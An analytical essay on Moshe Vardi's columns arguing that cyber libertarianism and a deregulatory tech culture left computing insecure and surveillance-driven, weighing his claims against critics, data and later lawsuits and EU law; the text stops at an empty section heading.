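# Moshe Vardi on cyber libertarianism and the ethical crisis of the tech industry

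## What is cyber libertarianism, and why does Vardi blame it for insecure computers?

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University, known for his work in logic, computational complexity (how hard problems are for a computer to solve) and formal methods, which use mathematics to check that hardware and software behave as intended. Since 2017 he has also persistently criticized his own industry. In short magazine columns, he has argued that a dislike of government rules left computing insecure, dependent on surveillance and harmful to society. In 2019 he denied that computing had an ethical crisis, but in 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong.

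The columns appear in Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which describes itself as the world's largest educational and scientific computing society. Each column fills one page, which leaves room for a claim and some examples but seldom for a full argument. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, Vardi recalled that around 2004, after the dot-com crash, people in the field were worried about the offshoring of computing jobs. ACM's chief executive, John White, asked him to help lead a study of offshoring, which came out in 2006, and then to take over the magazine. Vardi edited it from 2008 to 2017 and has been a senior editor since.

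### An Internet without governments

Cyber libertarianism is the view that governments should leave the Internet to govern itself, with little or no regulation. Its best-known statement is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* by John Perry Barlow, a rancher, lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Barlow wrote it in Davos on 8 February 1996, the day a new American telecommunications law came into being, and addressed it to governments as "you weary giants of flesh and steel". The World Economic Forum republished it in 2018.

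Barlow argued that governments derive their just powers from consent, which the people of the Internet never gave. He also argued that cyberspace lies outside all national borders, and that states cannot keep order there by physical force because online identities have no bodies. He believed order would still emerge from "ethics, enlightened self-interest, and the commonweal", with the Golden Rule as the one law that everybody online would recognize. This last claim matters most for Vardi because it is a prediction about how people behave when no outside authority constrains them.

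The label "cyber libertarianism" came from critics, including the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner, who used it in a 1997 essay. The Living Library credits it to him together with the media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron and the journalist Paulina Borsook. Winner saw an "ecstatic enthusiasm" for electronic life joined to right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom. He complained that its adherents were vague about power, and he asked who would gain from the changes, who would lose, and who would get to decide. Fernhout (2010) shared that passage with a mailing list in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*. The late David Golumbia defined the term more sharply in his 2024 book *Cyberlibertarianism*. Publishers Weekly's review quotes his definition as the view that digital technology is, or should be, "beyond the oversight of democratic governments".

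Vardi defines cyber libertarianism more mildly than any of these, as the belief that "individuals should be at liberty to pursue their own tastes and interests online". Taken literally, that describes a person's freedom to read and post, which has little to do with whether a software company must test its code. He goes on to attack a different claim, the industry saying that "regulation stifles innovation". Some people openly defended that saying at the time. *Permissionless Innovation & Cybersecurity* (2016) appeared on Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose motto is about keeping politicians' hands off the Net "& everything else related to technology".

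### Why security loses to functionality

Vardi linked cyber libertarianism to insecure computers in "Cyber Insecurity and Cyber Libertarianism", his editor's letter in the May 2017 issue of Communications of the ACM. He began with recent security failures. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed a breach targeting the records of as many as 18 million people. Two breaches at Yahoo compromised more than a billion accounts. WikiLeaks published close to 20,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee, and American intelligence agencies held the Russian government responsible. In October 2016 fake calls flooded emergency centers in at least 12 states. Seventy years into the computer age, he wrote, "we still do not seem to know how to build secure information systems". By then ACM had given three Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, for cryptography and none for cybersecurity.

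His explanation is commercial. Customers buy a system for what it does, so companies build that first and patch security holes as people find them. Patching does work, and Vardi granted that Windows 10 was far more secure than Windows XP. But companies also keep adding features and products, which bring new holes. Judging by the number of publicized breaches and attacks, he did not think engineers were closing old vulnerabilities faster than they were opening new ones.

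That is weak evidence, because the count of publicized breaches also rises when more systems go online, attackers have more to gain, and laws require companies to disclose breaches. Vardi corrects for this kind of growth in his other example, car safety, where he finds a long decline in deaths per mile driven, but he offers no such rate for computers.

Vardi based his remedy mainly on the example of cars, arguing that driving became safer mostly because governments regulated it, and that carmakers kept innovating anyway. He dated the National Transportation Safety Board to 1926 and asked why there was no National Cyber Security Board. However, the transportation board dates from 1967, while 1926 is the year of a civil aviation law. The board also cannot issue rules; it investigates accidents and recommends changes. The federal vehicle safety standards that followed a 1966 act would have been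 a better example. The United States later tried something close to what he asked for. A Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the transportation board, started work in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

Vardi brought up cyber libertarianism only in the last paragraph of the column. He attributed companies' neglect of security to the market and used the ideology to explain why nobody had made them do otherwise. He called the attitude common in the tech community and concluded that it was "time to get governments involved, via laws and regulations". He did not show that the attitude had blocked any particular law. Lobbying or the difficulty of writing a workable rule could also explain the lack of regulation.

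In his 2019 paper "Cybersecurity is not very important", quoted in Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019), Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota conceded that breaches are rising. But he argued that hysteria about them is rising faster, and that the world is doing well and has had no giant digital catastrophe. This is a fair answer to Vardi's more alarming claims about power grids and the financial system. It has less force against Vardi's later argument that ordinary losses fall on the wrong people.

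### What governments could do, and what gets in the way

Fred Schneider, a security researcher at Cornell University, had discussed these matters with Vardi for two years before the 2017 column. He replied with "Impediments with Policy Interventions to Foster Cybersecurity" in the March 2018 issue of Communications of the ACM. He agreed that governments can push people toward security they would not otherwise buy, but disputed that the knowledge is missing, writing that "we do know how to build more-secure systems than we are deploying today".

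An example had appeared a few pages after Vardi's column. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, described in Communications of the ACM how its compiler rules out null-pointer errors, which occur when a program tries to use an object that is not there. He had presented the idea in 2005, yet in November 2016 alone, a public vulnerability database listed such errors in products from Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and Cisco. Meyer was promoting his own language, and he said converting old code to it was painful. Still, big vendors had not adopted a known fix, which fits Schneider's diagnosis better than the idea that people generally don't know how to build secure software.

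Schneider worried that "government should intervene" does not specify an intervention. Consumers, taxpayers or investors have to pay for secure systems through higher prices, taxes or lower profits, and these groups "are just us". A return-on-investment calculation cannot settle how much to spend, because nobody has a good measure of how secure a system is or can quantify the harm of leaving it insecure. The cost of recovering data, for example, does not include the harm from lost reputations and leaked secrets. The spending also never ends, because new vulnerabilities keep surfacing and the environment a program runs in keeps changing.

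Security has drawbacks besides its financial cost. A system can check every request against a user's identity and past actions, or it can isolate programs from one another. Both methods block some harmless actions along with the harmful ones, and users switch them off to get their work done. Monitoring reduces privacy. Authenticating people removes their anonymity, and authenticating programs lets a company block its competitors' software. Countries weigh these values differently, so Schneider did not expect the whole Internet to have a single set of security goals.

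He then took up the tools that work for other dangerous products and explained why each transfers badly.

- *Liability.* A court has to compare what a product did with what it should have done. Software rarely comes with a full specification, because specifications are expensive to write and get in the way of later changes. A general list of acceptable behavior for, say, all email programs would miss attacks peculiar to one program, and it would also forbid some useful new uses.
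- *Insurance.* Insurers set prices from past losses, and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A new version of a program may have more holes than the old one. Industry standards would make prediction easier, but they would restrict software makers in the same way as the list of acceptable behavior, so Schneider expected the makers to dislike them.
- *Deterrence.* Punishing attackers means identifying them, and traffic that passes through many machines hides its origin. Those whom investigators do identify may live where the victim's government has no reach.

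Schneider concluded that it was too early to back any specific proposal because there had not yet been a national discussion of goals and costs. The obstacles he listed are hard to dispute, but they are a weaker argument for waiting than they seem. Car regulators also began without an agreed measure of safety or a settled view of what it was worth, and they developed both as part of their work. Schneider himself noted that governments routinely spend on defense and foreign aid without an objective measure of return.

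### Cyberspace and the physical world

Vardi criticized Barlow by name in the same March 2018 issue of Communications of the ACM, a month after Barlow's death. In his column, "A Declaration of the Dependence of Cyberspace", Vardi called Barlow's 1996 text naïve but acknowledged that the Internet had then been something of a New World, not yet controlled by giant corporations.

Vardi argues that nobody can separate cyberspace from physical space, any more than mind from body. Newspapers were struggling because their advertising had moved to the Web, mostly to Google and Facebook. Shops were closing as trade went online, and people feared a cyberattack that would knock out American power grids. The argument is well aimed at Barlow, who had acknowledged the physical world but separated it from cyberspace, declaring "our virtual selves" immune to government while consenting to government rule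 "over our bodies". That division fails in Vardi's examples, because a reporter who loses her job to online advertising, or a household that loses power to an intruder abroad, suffers bodily and financially from events in cyberspace.

Most of the column is about bitcoin, which Vardi considered the height of techno-utopian hubris. Bitcoin's inventor had wanted cryptographic proof to replace trust in payments. Vardi replied that a currency also needs a steady value and a managed supply. Central banks constantly adjust the supply of money, aiming for about 2 percent inflation a year, while bitcoin's supply has a fixed limit and traders set its price. He therefore called the idea that such currencies would replace state money "a delusion", predicted that the bubble would burst at an unpredictable time, and warned that the damage could spread through the financial system.

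The forecast has been only partly right so far. Bitcoin had peaked near $20,000 in December 2017 and fell below $3,500 a year later, so a crash did come. It then rose above $60,000 in 2021, lost roughly three quarters of its value by the end of 2022, and passed $100,000 in December 2024. If "bubble" meant that the price would collapse and stay down, the forecast has been wrong so far, though it gave no date and could still come true. The failure of the exchange FTX in November 2022 wiped out customers and lenders within the cryptocurrency business but did not set off a general financial crisis. Vardi looks right that bitcoin would not replace state money. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021 but stopped requiring shops to accept it in early 2025.

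ITIF's *A Declaration of the Interdependence of Cyberspace* (2013) answered Barlow in his own style before Vardi did, and argued that his ideas were already wrong in 1996, not merely out of date. But Barlow also has defenders, and several of them wrote for a 2019 symposium in his memory. Its organizer, the Duke law professor James Boyle, asked whether later evils had discredited Barlow's vision, and answered in *The Past and Future of the Internet* (2019) that there were "arguments both ways".

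Cohn (2019) gives the fullest defense, in *Inventing the Future*. Cindy Cohn worked with Barlow at EFF for decades, and she thinks critics miss that his declaration was an attempt to bring about a good future by describing it. In a 2015 letter he said he had always known that people were building "the most penetrating and total surveillance system that could be imagined", and that he "predicted Utopia" to give liberty a head start. Cohn also argues that governments were the right target in 1996, since Washington was trying to suppress "indecent" speech online and to make every telephone line easy to tap. She credits Barlow's vision, with help from lawyers, for the Supreme Court's 1997 decision to give Internet speech full constitutional protection, and she counts the end of government limits on encryption tools among the movement's gains. That last gain bears directly on Vardi's subject,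 because the limits were an obstacle to security and people with Barlow's instincts got them removed.

The 2015 letter is a recollection from nineteen years later, so it is weak evidence of what Barlow thought in Davos. Cohn's concessions are more informative. She calls his claims about enforcement factually wrong, because governments could still hold people in their territory answerable for what they did online. She grants that the new social contract has not appeared, "at least not yet and not at scale", that a few companies now hold power over speech and privacy, and that users need "law and policy" as well as tools. She also wishes for a world where those who profit from a technology bear the cost of its mistakes. That leaves her and Vardi disagreeing mainly about tone and about how far to trust governments with power.

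At the same symposium, the economist Benjamin Edelman made the sharper criticism. Edelman (2019), in *Revisiting Barlow's Misplaced Optimism*, argued that the Golden Rule works among people of roughly equal power, which an ordinary user doesn't have against a giant social network. He also reported that courts and regulators had won refunds for parents whose children ran up charges in online games, and that police raids in several countries had reduced fake technical-support calls. These cases support Vardi's position better than the car analogy does, since they concern the Internet itself. But they involve fraud and unfair charges, where the wrong is easy to recognize, and a flaw in a million lines of code is harder to take to court.

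### Insecurity as a market failure

Vardi returned to security in November 2022 with "Accountability and Liability in Computing", published in Communications of the ACM. He quoted his sentence from 2017 and said he would change only the number, from 70 years to 75, but his emphasis had shifted. He now attributed the trouble not just to a missing technical solution but to "a market failure", meaning that buyers and sellers who pursue their own interests produce a bad result for society. He had already accused computer science of neglecting resilience, including security, in "Efficiency vs. Resilience", a 2020 column in the same magazine. Security reduces performance, and market players seem reluctant to accept that loss.

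An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a firm sells a program to a million customers. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that intruders exploit a flaw in it, and a break-in costs the customers $50 million in total, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. By spending $2 million a year on better testing, the firm could cut the chance to 2 percent and the expected harm to $1 million. The testing would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, but the firm would lose the $2 million it spent, because its license leaves the customers to bear the damage. If the law made the firm pay a share *s* of the damage, testing would save it $4 million × *s* a year, which exceeds the $2 million cost when *s* is greater than one half.

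Customers would buy the more secure program if they could recognize it, since it would cost each of them $2 more and save each of them $4 on average. But if nobody can measure security, as Schneider observed, buyers cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, and the careless one is cheaper. Some of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing, which economists call an externality. Vardi uses that word for the whole lack of accountability in computing, conflating harm to bystanders with buyers' inability to judge security. The distinction matters because honest security labels might help buyers but would do nothing for bystanders.

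Click-through licenses keep *s* near zero by typically disclaiming all damages "to the extent not prohibited by applicable law". Companies reply that the customer agreed, an argument Vardi calls a red herring. Lawyers call an agreement an adhesion contract when one side was too weak to negotiate the terms, and courts have long struck out especially unfair terms in such contracts. Vardi argues that the waivers may have been reasonable when all computing was experimental but no longer are. He admits that he does not know why courts have not acted, and he wants legislators to act instead. He asks for strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless.

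Vardi cited the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that software makers' freedom from liability was eroding accountability. He also borrowed her example of the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. Schneider's objection still applies, however, because the law punished a builder who "has not made his work sound", and strict liability today likewise requires a defect. A court would not have to decide whether a software maker was careless, but it would still have to decide what counts as sound software. Software also differs from houses, most of which collapse without anyone attacking them. Edelman asked whether the blame for a hack lies with the user, the company whose product let the intruder in, or the intruder.

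Vardi's main new example shows why that question matters. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American East Coast, to halt its pipeline. The company's chief executive told the Senate that the intruders had come in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. A rule making software vendors pay for defects would have done little to prevent this, though one making the pipeline's operator pay for the disruption might have done more. The market-failure argument applies to operators as well as vendors, since Colonial did not bear the full cost of the shortage, but the liability Vardi proposes falls on vendors.

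European law has since moved much closer to Vardi's position. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, makes its producer strictly liable for defects, and forbids contract terms that exclude this liability. A third party's attack does not reduce the producer's liability if a defect contributed to the harm. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy in themselves, so the Yahoo breaches in Vardi's first column would mostly fall outside the directive. The EU Cyber Resilience Act aims to prevent harm by requiring makers to design products securely and keep patching them. Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most of the act's other provisions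 apply from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. In the United States, the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 proposed a law to stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract. Congress has not passed one, and in June 2025 President Trump removed from a Biden order a plan to require suppliers of federal software to submit evidence of secure development.

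## How does Vardi explain the harms of free services and social media?

Vardi blamed insecure computers on a market that works badly. In "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet", a July 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, he argued that online surveillance arose because a market never formed.

### How free services came to depend on surveillance

Vardi's explanation begins with the American counterculture of the late 1960s, which he connects to the Internet through Stewart Brand. Brand edited the Whole Earth Catalog, a counterculture magazine and product guide, and in 1985 helped found the WELL, an early online community. At a hackers' conference in 1984, he told Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, and then that "information wants to be free", because distributing it kept getting cheaper. Technology activists forgot the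 first remark and turned the second into a principle that Vardi calls information freedom, which holds that online information and services should cost the user nothing.

By the time search engines and social networks became businesses, in the late 1990s and mid-2000s, users took free access for granted. Companies that could not charge them sold advertising instead. Advertisers wanted personal data to reach likely buyers, and the Internet became, in Vardi's words, "a huge surveillance machine". Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for making a profit by collecting and using personal data, chiefly to target advertising.

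According to Vardi, users therefore give up their personal information and also pay what he calls an invisible tax, because advertisers add the cost of advertising to the price of their goods. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Nearly all of it comes from advertising, and about 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps each day. If advertisers passed on the whole cost, it would average about $57 per user per year. The real figure is probably lower, since advertising can also help a cheaper seller find customers. But shoppers pay the tax whether or not they use Facebook, and it doesn't appear on their bills.

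The first links in this chain are the weakest. American radio and television gave away programs and sold advertising decades before the hippie movement. Brand's own reason also points to economics, because competition pushes the price of something that costs almost nothing to copy toward zero. Vardi compares free information to the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of how people acting in their own interest ruin a resource they share. However, reading an encyclopedia article doesn't use it up the way overgrazing uses up a pasture.

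### Would the tracking stop if users paid?

Vardi ended by asking whether it was too late to "ditch the ad-based business model", but did not say how a paid Internet would work. In *The Internet Commons*, Dylan Holmes (2018) shared Vardi's alarm about surveillance and tried to fill in the details of the proposal before disagreeing with it. He noted that newspapers, email providers and video services already charged users and that no law stopped others from doing so. He suspected the main obstacle was that people hate paying for websites, though he admitted he had no data.

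His main objection is that advertising would stay profitable even if users paid. The Internet is a good place to advertise because so many people use it, and a company that charges for subscriptions can still sell ads and data. His view gained support in January 2024, when Amazon began showing ads to people who already paid for Prime Video and charging extra to remove them.

Holmes also valued free access more highly than Vardi did. He compared it to free public education, since anyone with a connection can take a course or look something up. A paid Internet would keep out people without money. A version of this problem arose in November 2023, when Meta offered European users a choice between paying a monthly fee, starting at €9.99, and accepting personalized ads. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because users who did not pay had no equivalent service that used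 less of their data.

Holmes then held the companies responsible. Free access may have tempted them to track people, but they chose to do it, and he thought a company that could not survive without surveillance should close. They had a choice because advertising does not require tracking. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a report on Facebook's role in Myanmar, recommends contextual advertising, which matches an ad to the page instead of the person. Tracking may earn more, but free access does not force companies to use it.

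Vardi cited Ethan Zuckerman, then director of the MIT Center for Civic Media, as calling information freedom the Internet's "original sin". Holmes pointed out that this was wrong. Zuckerman wrote in The Atlantic that "advertising is the original sin of the Web", as quoted in Wordyard's *20 years is plenty* (2014). He confirmed this in a radio interview on WUWM (2014), where he also apologized for helping to invent the pop-up ad. He was describing his own experience at Tripod, a company that hosted personal homepages. According to Digiday's *Is advertising really the Web's 'original sin'?*, advertising got Tripod funded, and analyzing users' pages to target ads got it acquired.

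Zuckerman did connect the two things. The Escapist reported that he described the Internet as supported by advertising and "free as in beer", a programmers' phrase for something that costs no money. But he held people like himself responsible, writing that "we've trained Internet users" to expect companies to profile them, whereas in Vardi's account users expected free services and companies adapted.

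Vardi's faith in prices also fits badly with his columns on security, where he traces the problem to customers' inability to tell a careful vendor from a careless one. Subscribers cannot see what a company does with their data either, so paying a monthly bill would not help them choose a company that respects their privacy.

### The case for friction

Vardi's other explanation starts with computer scientists' habit of trying to remove all friction, meaning any cost, delay or effort that slows an action. He set it out in "Fricative Computing", a Communications of the ACM column apparently from around 2013. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of "frictionless sharing" as a goal. Vardi replied that a mechanical engineer who wanted to eliminate friction altogether would seem insane. He wrote that people, himself included, send too much email because it costs nothing to send.

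His most serious example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 600 points in five minutes. Vardi wrote that American regulators had identified the cause as high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders faster than any person could. But in their report, the regulators traced the start of the fall to a single large sale of stock-index futures by a mutual fund company, whose program sold regardless of price. They found that high-frequency traders then made things worse. The report also contains better evidence for friction than Vardi gave. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in those futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

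"Move fast and break things" was Facebook's motto until 2014. It meant that programmers should accept some mistakes so they could work faster. Vardi used it as the title of a column dated September 2018 (Vardi, 2018), although the footnotes of his January 2024 column date it to May 2013 and "Fricative Computing" to May 2020. He traced the attitude to Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor who described how simple, cheap products can start at the bottom of a market and eventually displace established firms. Scholars disputed how well the theory makes predictions, but Vardi thought this hardly mattered, because executives believed it and treated a description of business as an instruction. His example was Uber, which offered a much better service than taxis and ignored local laws that stood in its way. He showed that the two ideas are alike, but not that Facebook got its motto from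 Christensen.

The COVID-19 pandemic led Vardi to a broader claim about efficiency. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (2020), he borrowed a distinction from the Wall Street Journal columnist William Galston: efficiency comes from adapting as well as possible to the present environment, while resilience is the ability to adapt when the environment changes. For example, Google's original ranking method, PageRank, judged a page by the number and quality of the links to it, which worked until website owners learned to arrange links to rise in the results. Two years later, in Communications of the ACM, Vardi wrote that he had "grossly underestimated" the drawbacks of efficiency, citing a worldwide shortage of computer chips.

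Vardi blames frictionless sharing for fake news and extreme content, and he treats it as part of the same problem as chip shortages. But the two differ. A supply chain without spare capacity fails when something unexpected happens, while a social network that spreads an inflammatory post to millions may be working as its owner designed it to, since people who stay longer see more ads. The fault there is in what the company chose to maximize.

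### Does slowing people down help?

Vardi offered no test of friction on social media, but *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Complexity, reviews some. Its best-known case is Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, where users often reported people as "suspicious" based on race alone. In 2016 Nextdoor replaced the empty text box with a series of questions. Anyone who described a person's appearance had to give details besides race, such as clothing and shoes, before continuing. The company reported 75 percent less racial profiling. It also found that 50 percent more users abandoned their reports, some of which may have been worth making. Nextdoor never published the study, though Garland and colleagues checked it with former employees.

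Friction does less when it slows all sharing equally. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 shared posts are false and a delay stops half of all sharing. Users then share 500 posts, 150 of them false, and the proportion is still 30 percent. Similarly, in a simulation in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), friction alone did not raise the average quality of posts, and a post's quality still had almost no correlation with its popularity. Both measures improved when the prompts also taught users to recognize quality, and occasional prompts with learning worked better than heavy restrictions. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, proposed a field experiment to test this on real users.

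The number of false posts matters as well as the average quality. If the 300 false posts were calls to attack someone, halving them would do a lot of good even if their share stayed at 30 percent. Limits on the whole network, such as WhatsApp's cap on forwarding messages, aim for this kind of reduction. Garland and colleagues found such measures more reliable at scale than prompts to individuals, but also wrote that little is known about how well friction works at different scales. This evidence supports Vardi's view that zero friction is the wrong goal, but leaves open his harder question of how much friction is right.

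### "Blood on your hands"

Vardi brought these arguments together in January 2024, in *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!* He asked how a technology that had seemed "cool" a decade earlier had become "an assault weapon". He answered that the pursuit of efficiency had removed friction, excused breaking things and let a few giant companies dominate. He wanted all computing professionals to accept responsibility. His three main pieces of evidence differ considerably in strength.

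The first concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2017 the country's security forces killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Amnesty International concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to these abuses because Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees and twelve experts, and studied internal company documents. They found that activists had warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and that in mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. Meta supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing stickers that users could put on hateful posts. But an activist who had promoted the campaign said that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people. Meta admitted in 2018 that it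 had not done enough.

This is strong evidence that Meta could have foreseen the danger and did little about it, but weaker evidence of how much difference the algorithms made. Myanmar's government had persecuted the Rohingya for decades, and the army planned and carried out the killing. Several of the most damaging internal documents date from 2019 and describe Facebook in general, and Meta declined to answer Amnesty's questions about the years before 2017. Nobody knows how many people would have died if Facebook had shown posts chronologically. Vardi reported the accusation fairly, but he went from one company's conduct to the guilt of a whole profession without explaining what a database researcher, for example, had done wrong.

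His second piece of evidence is the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14, which nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017. Vardi noted that Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and Facebook its iPhone app in July 2008, and asked, "Coincidence?" His figures are correct. *Death rates due to suicide and homicide among persons aged 10–24* (Curtin and Heron, 2019) reported a rise from 0.9 to 2.5 deaths per 100,000, or roughly 300 more deaths a year. But 2007 was a low point. The rate had been 1.5 in 2000, and it rose by about two thirds from then to 2017.

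The timing does not fit the iPhone well either. *Suicide and Homicide Death Rates Among Youth and Young Adults Aged 10–24* (Curtin and Garnett, 2023) shows that the largest yearly increase for this age group came between 2008 and 2009, when few children had smartphones and Instagram did not exist. Among people aged 20 to 24, the rate was already rising in 2001, though it rose faster after 2012, which fits the spread of smartphones better than Vardi's date does. Other explanations remain possible, and CWLA, a child-welfare organization, listed depression, drug use, stress and access to firearms when the 2019 figures came out.

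Research has not settled whether social media harms mental health. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the studies did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it recognized that some young people are harmed. Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but the largest ones studied adults. In a 2025 working paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 American election improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with leaving for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. These effects are small, and results from adults who left an app for six weeks are weak evidence of how growing up without it would affect someone.

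Vardi's third source is the collection of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021. He quotes the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that this referred only to girls who already had such problems, and that on all 11 other difficulties in the survey, such as loneliness, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The answers were also the girls' own opinions of how Instagram affected them, which may be mistaken in either direction. The documents are better evidence of what Facebook's staff knew than of Instagram's effects. Vardi also quotes a line that misinformation and violent content are "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which supports his argument about friction too, because resharing takes a single tap.

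Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, objected that none of this was new. He wrote that mass media had spread hate and misinformation "as efficiently as any computer network", and that the Internet had only ended the monopoly of companies and states. Myanmar gives him some support, since Amnesty International also found a 2016 article in the state press that called the Rohingya "human fleas". But a newspaper prints the same page for every reader, while Facebook's software picks posts for each person according to what keeps that person's attention. The harm done by older media is also hardly a defense of newer media, since an international tribunal convicted founders of a Rwandan radio station for their part in the 1994 genocide.

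Readers also argued about responsibility when theodp (2024) posted about the column on the technology forum Slashdot, in *Blaming Social Media, ACM Publication Argues Computing 'Has Blood On Its Hands'*. One compared Vardi's charge to blaming axe makers for axe murders. Another answered that Facebook employees who "maximize engagement" have known what they were doing for at least ten years. The axe comparison fails for these employees because an axe maker does not keep adjusting the axe after selling it.

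### Meta in court

American courts have since considered part of Vardi's charge. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found in 2026 that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reported that in March a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations of state law, with penalties of $375 million, and that the judge added $567 million in August. The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

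The largest case ended without a verdict on 26 August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately addicted children and hidden the harm. Florida did not join the settlement because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. The payment is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement does not establish that Instagram caused a mental health crisis, and the states could argue that Meta had misled parents without explaining the national suicide rate.

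Many of the settlement's terms resemble ideas in "Fricative Computing". Ortutay listed a hard cap on children's daily use, enforced pauses, limits on "like" counts and an end to notifications during school hours. The settlement leaves the advertising business in place. Other plaintiffs are still suing, and in October 2026 a court began choosing jurors for a trial of Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

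## Is the crisis one of ethics or of law, and why did Vardi change his mind?

The states that sued Meta accused it of breaking the law. In 2018, when public opinion turned against the big technology companies, many critics accused them of bad ethics instead. Vardi thought these critics had misidentified the problem, but he came to agree with them six years later.

### The scandal of 2018

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on 50 million Facebook users and built psychological profiles of voters from it. Yonatan Zunger (2018), a former Google engineer, wrote an opinion essay for The Boston Globe, *Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it*, which called the result a weapon that had worked as its makers intended. Vardi has twice quoted the headline as the newspaper's own assertion.

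Universities had begun adding ethics courses before the scandal. A New York Times report from February 2018, reprinted in Business Standard as *Tech's ethical dark side*, described a new course at Harvard and MIT on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence, and another at the University of Texas on ethics for computer scientists. Harvard also brought philosophers into ordinary computing classes. One of the philosophers told Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, that a separate course can suggest that ethics comes after the "real" work.

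Vardi taught a course on computing and ethics, but he doubted that teaching was the answer. In October 2018 he gave a talk in Toronto, *The Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (2018), a version of which he also gave at Microsoft Research as *An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* He opened with "Ender's Game", Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel about a boy who trains as a military commander on computer simulations and learns, after destroying the enemy's planet, that the battles were real. Vardi said that computer scientists had likewise discovered that computing "is not a game". But he called the ethical lens "too narrow" and asked who was steering technology. At a later symposium, according to a University of Utah report, he answered that technology companies and the marketplace were.

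### The case for law

In January 2019 Vardi turned the talk into a column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* His main example was again the car, as in 2017, but this time he started with the Ford Model T, the first mass-produced car, which went into production in 1908. Car crashes now kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for a century. Vardi credited safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws. He wrote that the solution was public policy and "not ethics training for drivers".

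He then applied this to surveillance capitalism, which was enormously profitable and, in many countries, legal. He thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up such a business because of scruples. If society found the business offensive, it should pass laws against it. Societies ban the trade in human organs because people find it repugnant, but the law, "not an ethics debate", enforces the ban.

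Vardi also changed his answer to the industry's claim that regulation stifles innovation. In 2017 he had replied that carmakers kept innovating under regulation. Now he agreed that regulation chills innovation and said that this was the point, because the public does not want every kind. He argued that regulation could also encourage useful innovation, as it had in fuel efficiency, but conceded that it is a blunt instrument with unpredictable effects. His new answer is better because it acknowledges the drawbacks of regulation and shifts the argument to which innovations are worth having.

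A longer version appeared in The Conversation in March 2019 as *Cars are regulated for safety*. In it, Vardi proposed modest rules: software licenses in plain language, quick disclosure of data breaches, and independent audits of programs that help judges make decisions. In the column he had called criticism of "unethical" business models misguided, but now he said he believed surveillance capitalism was unethical, and he asked for regulation "in addition to ethics education".

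### Drivers and engineers

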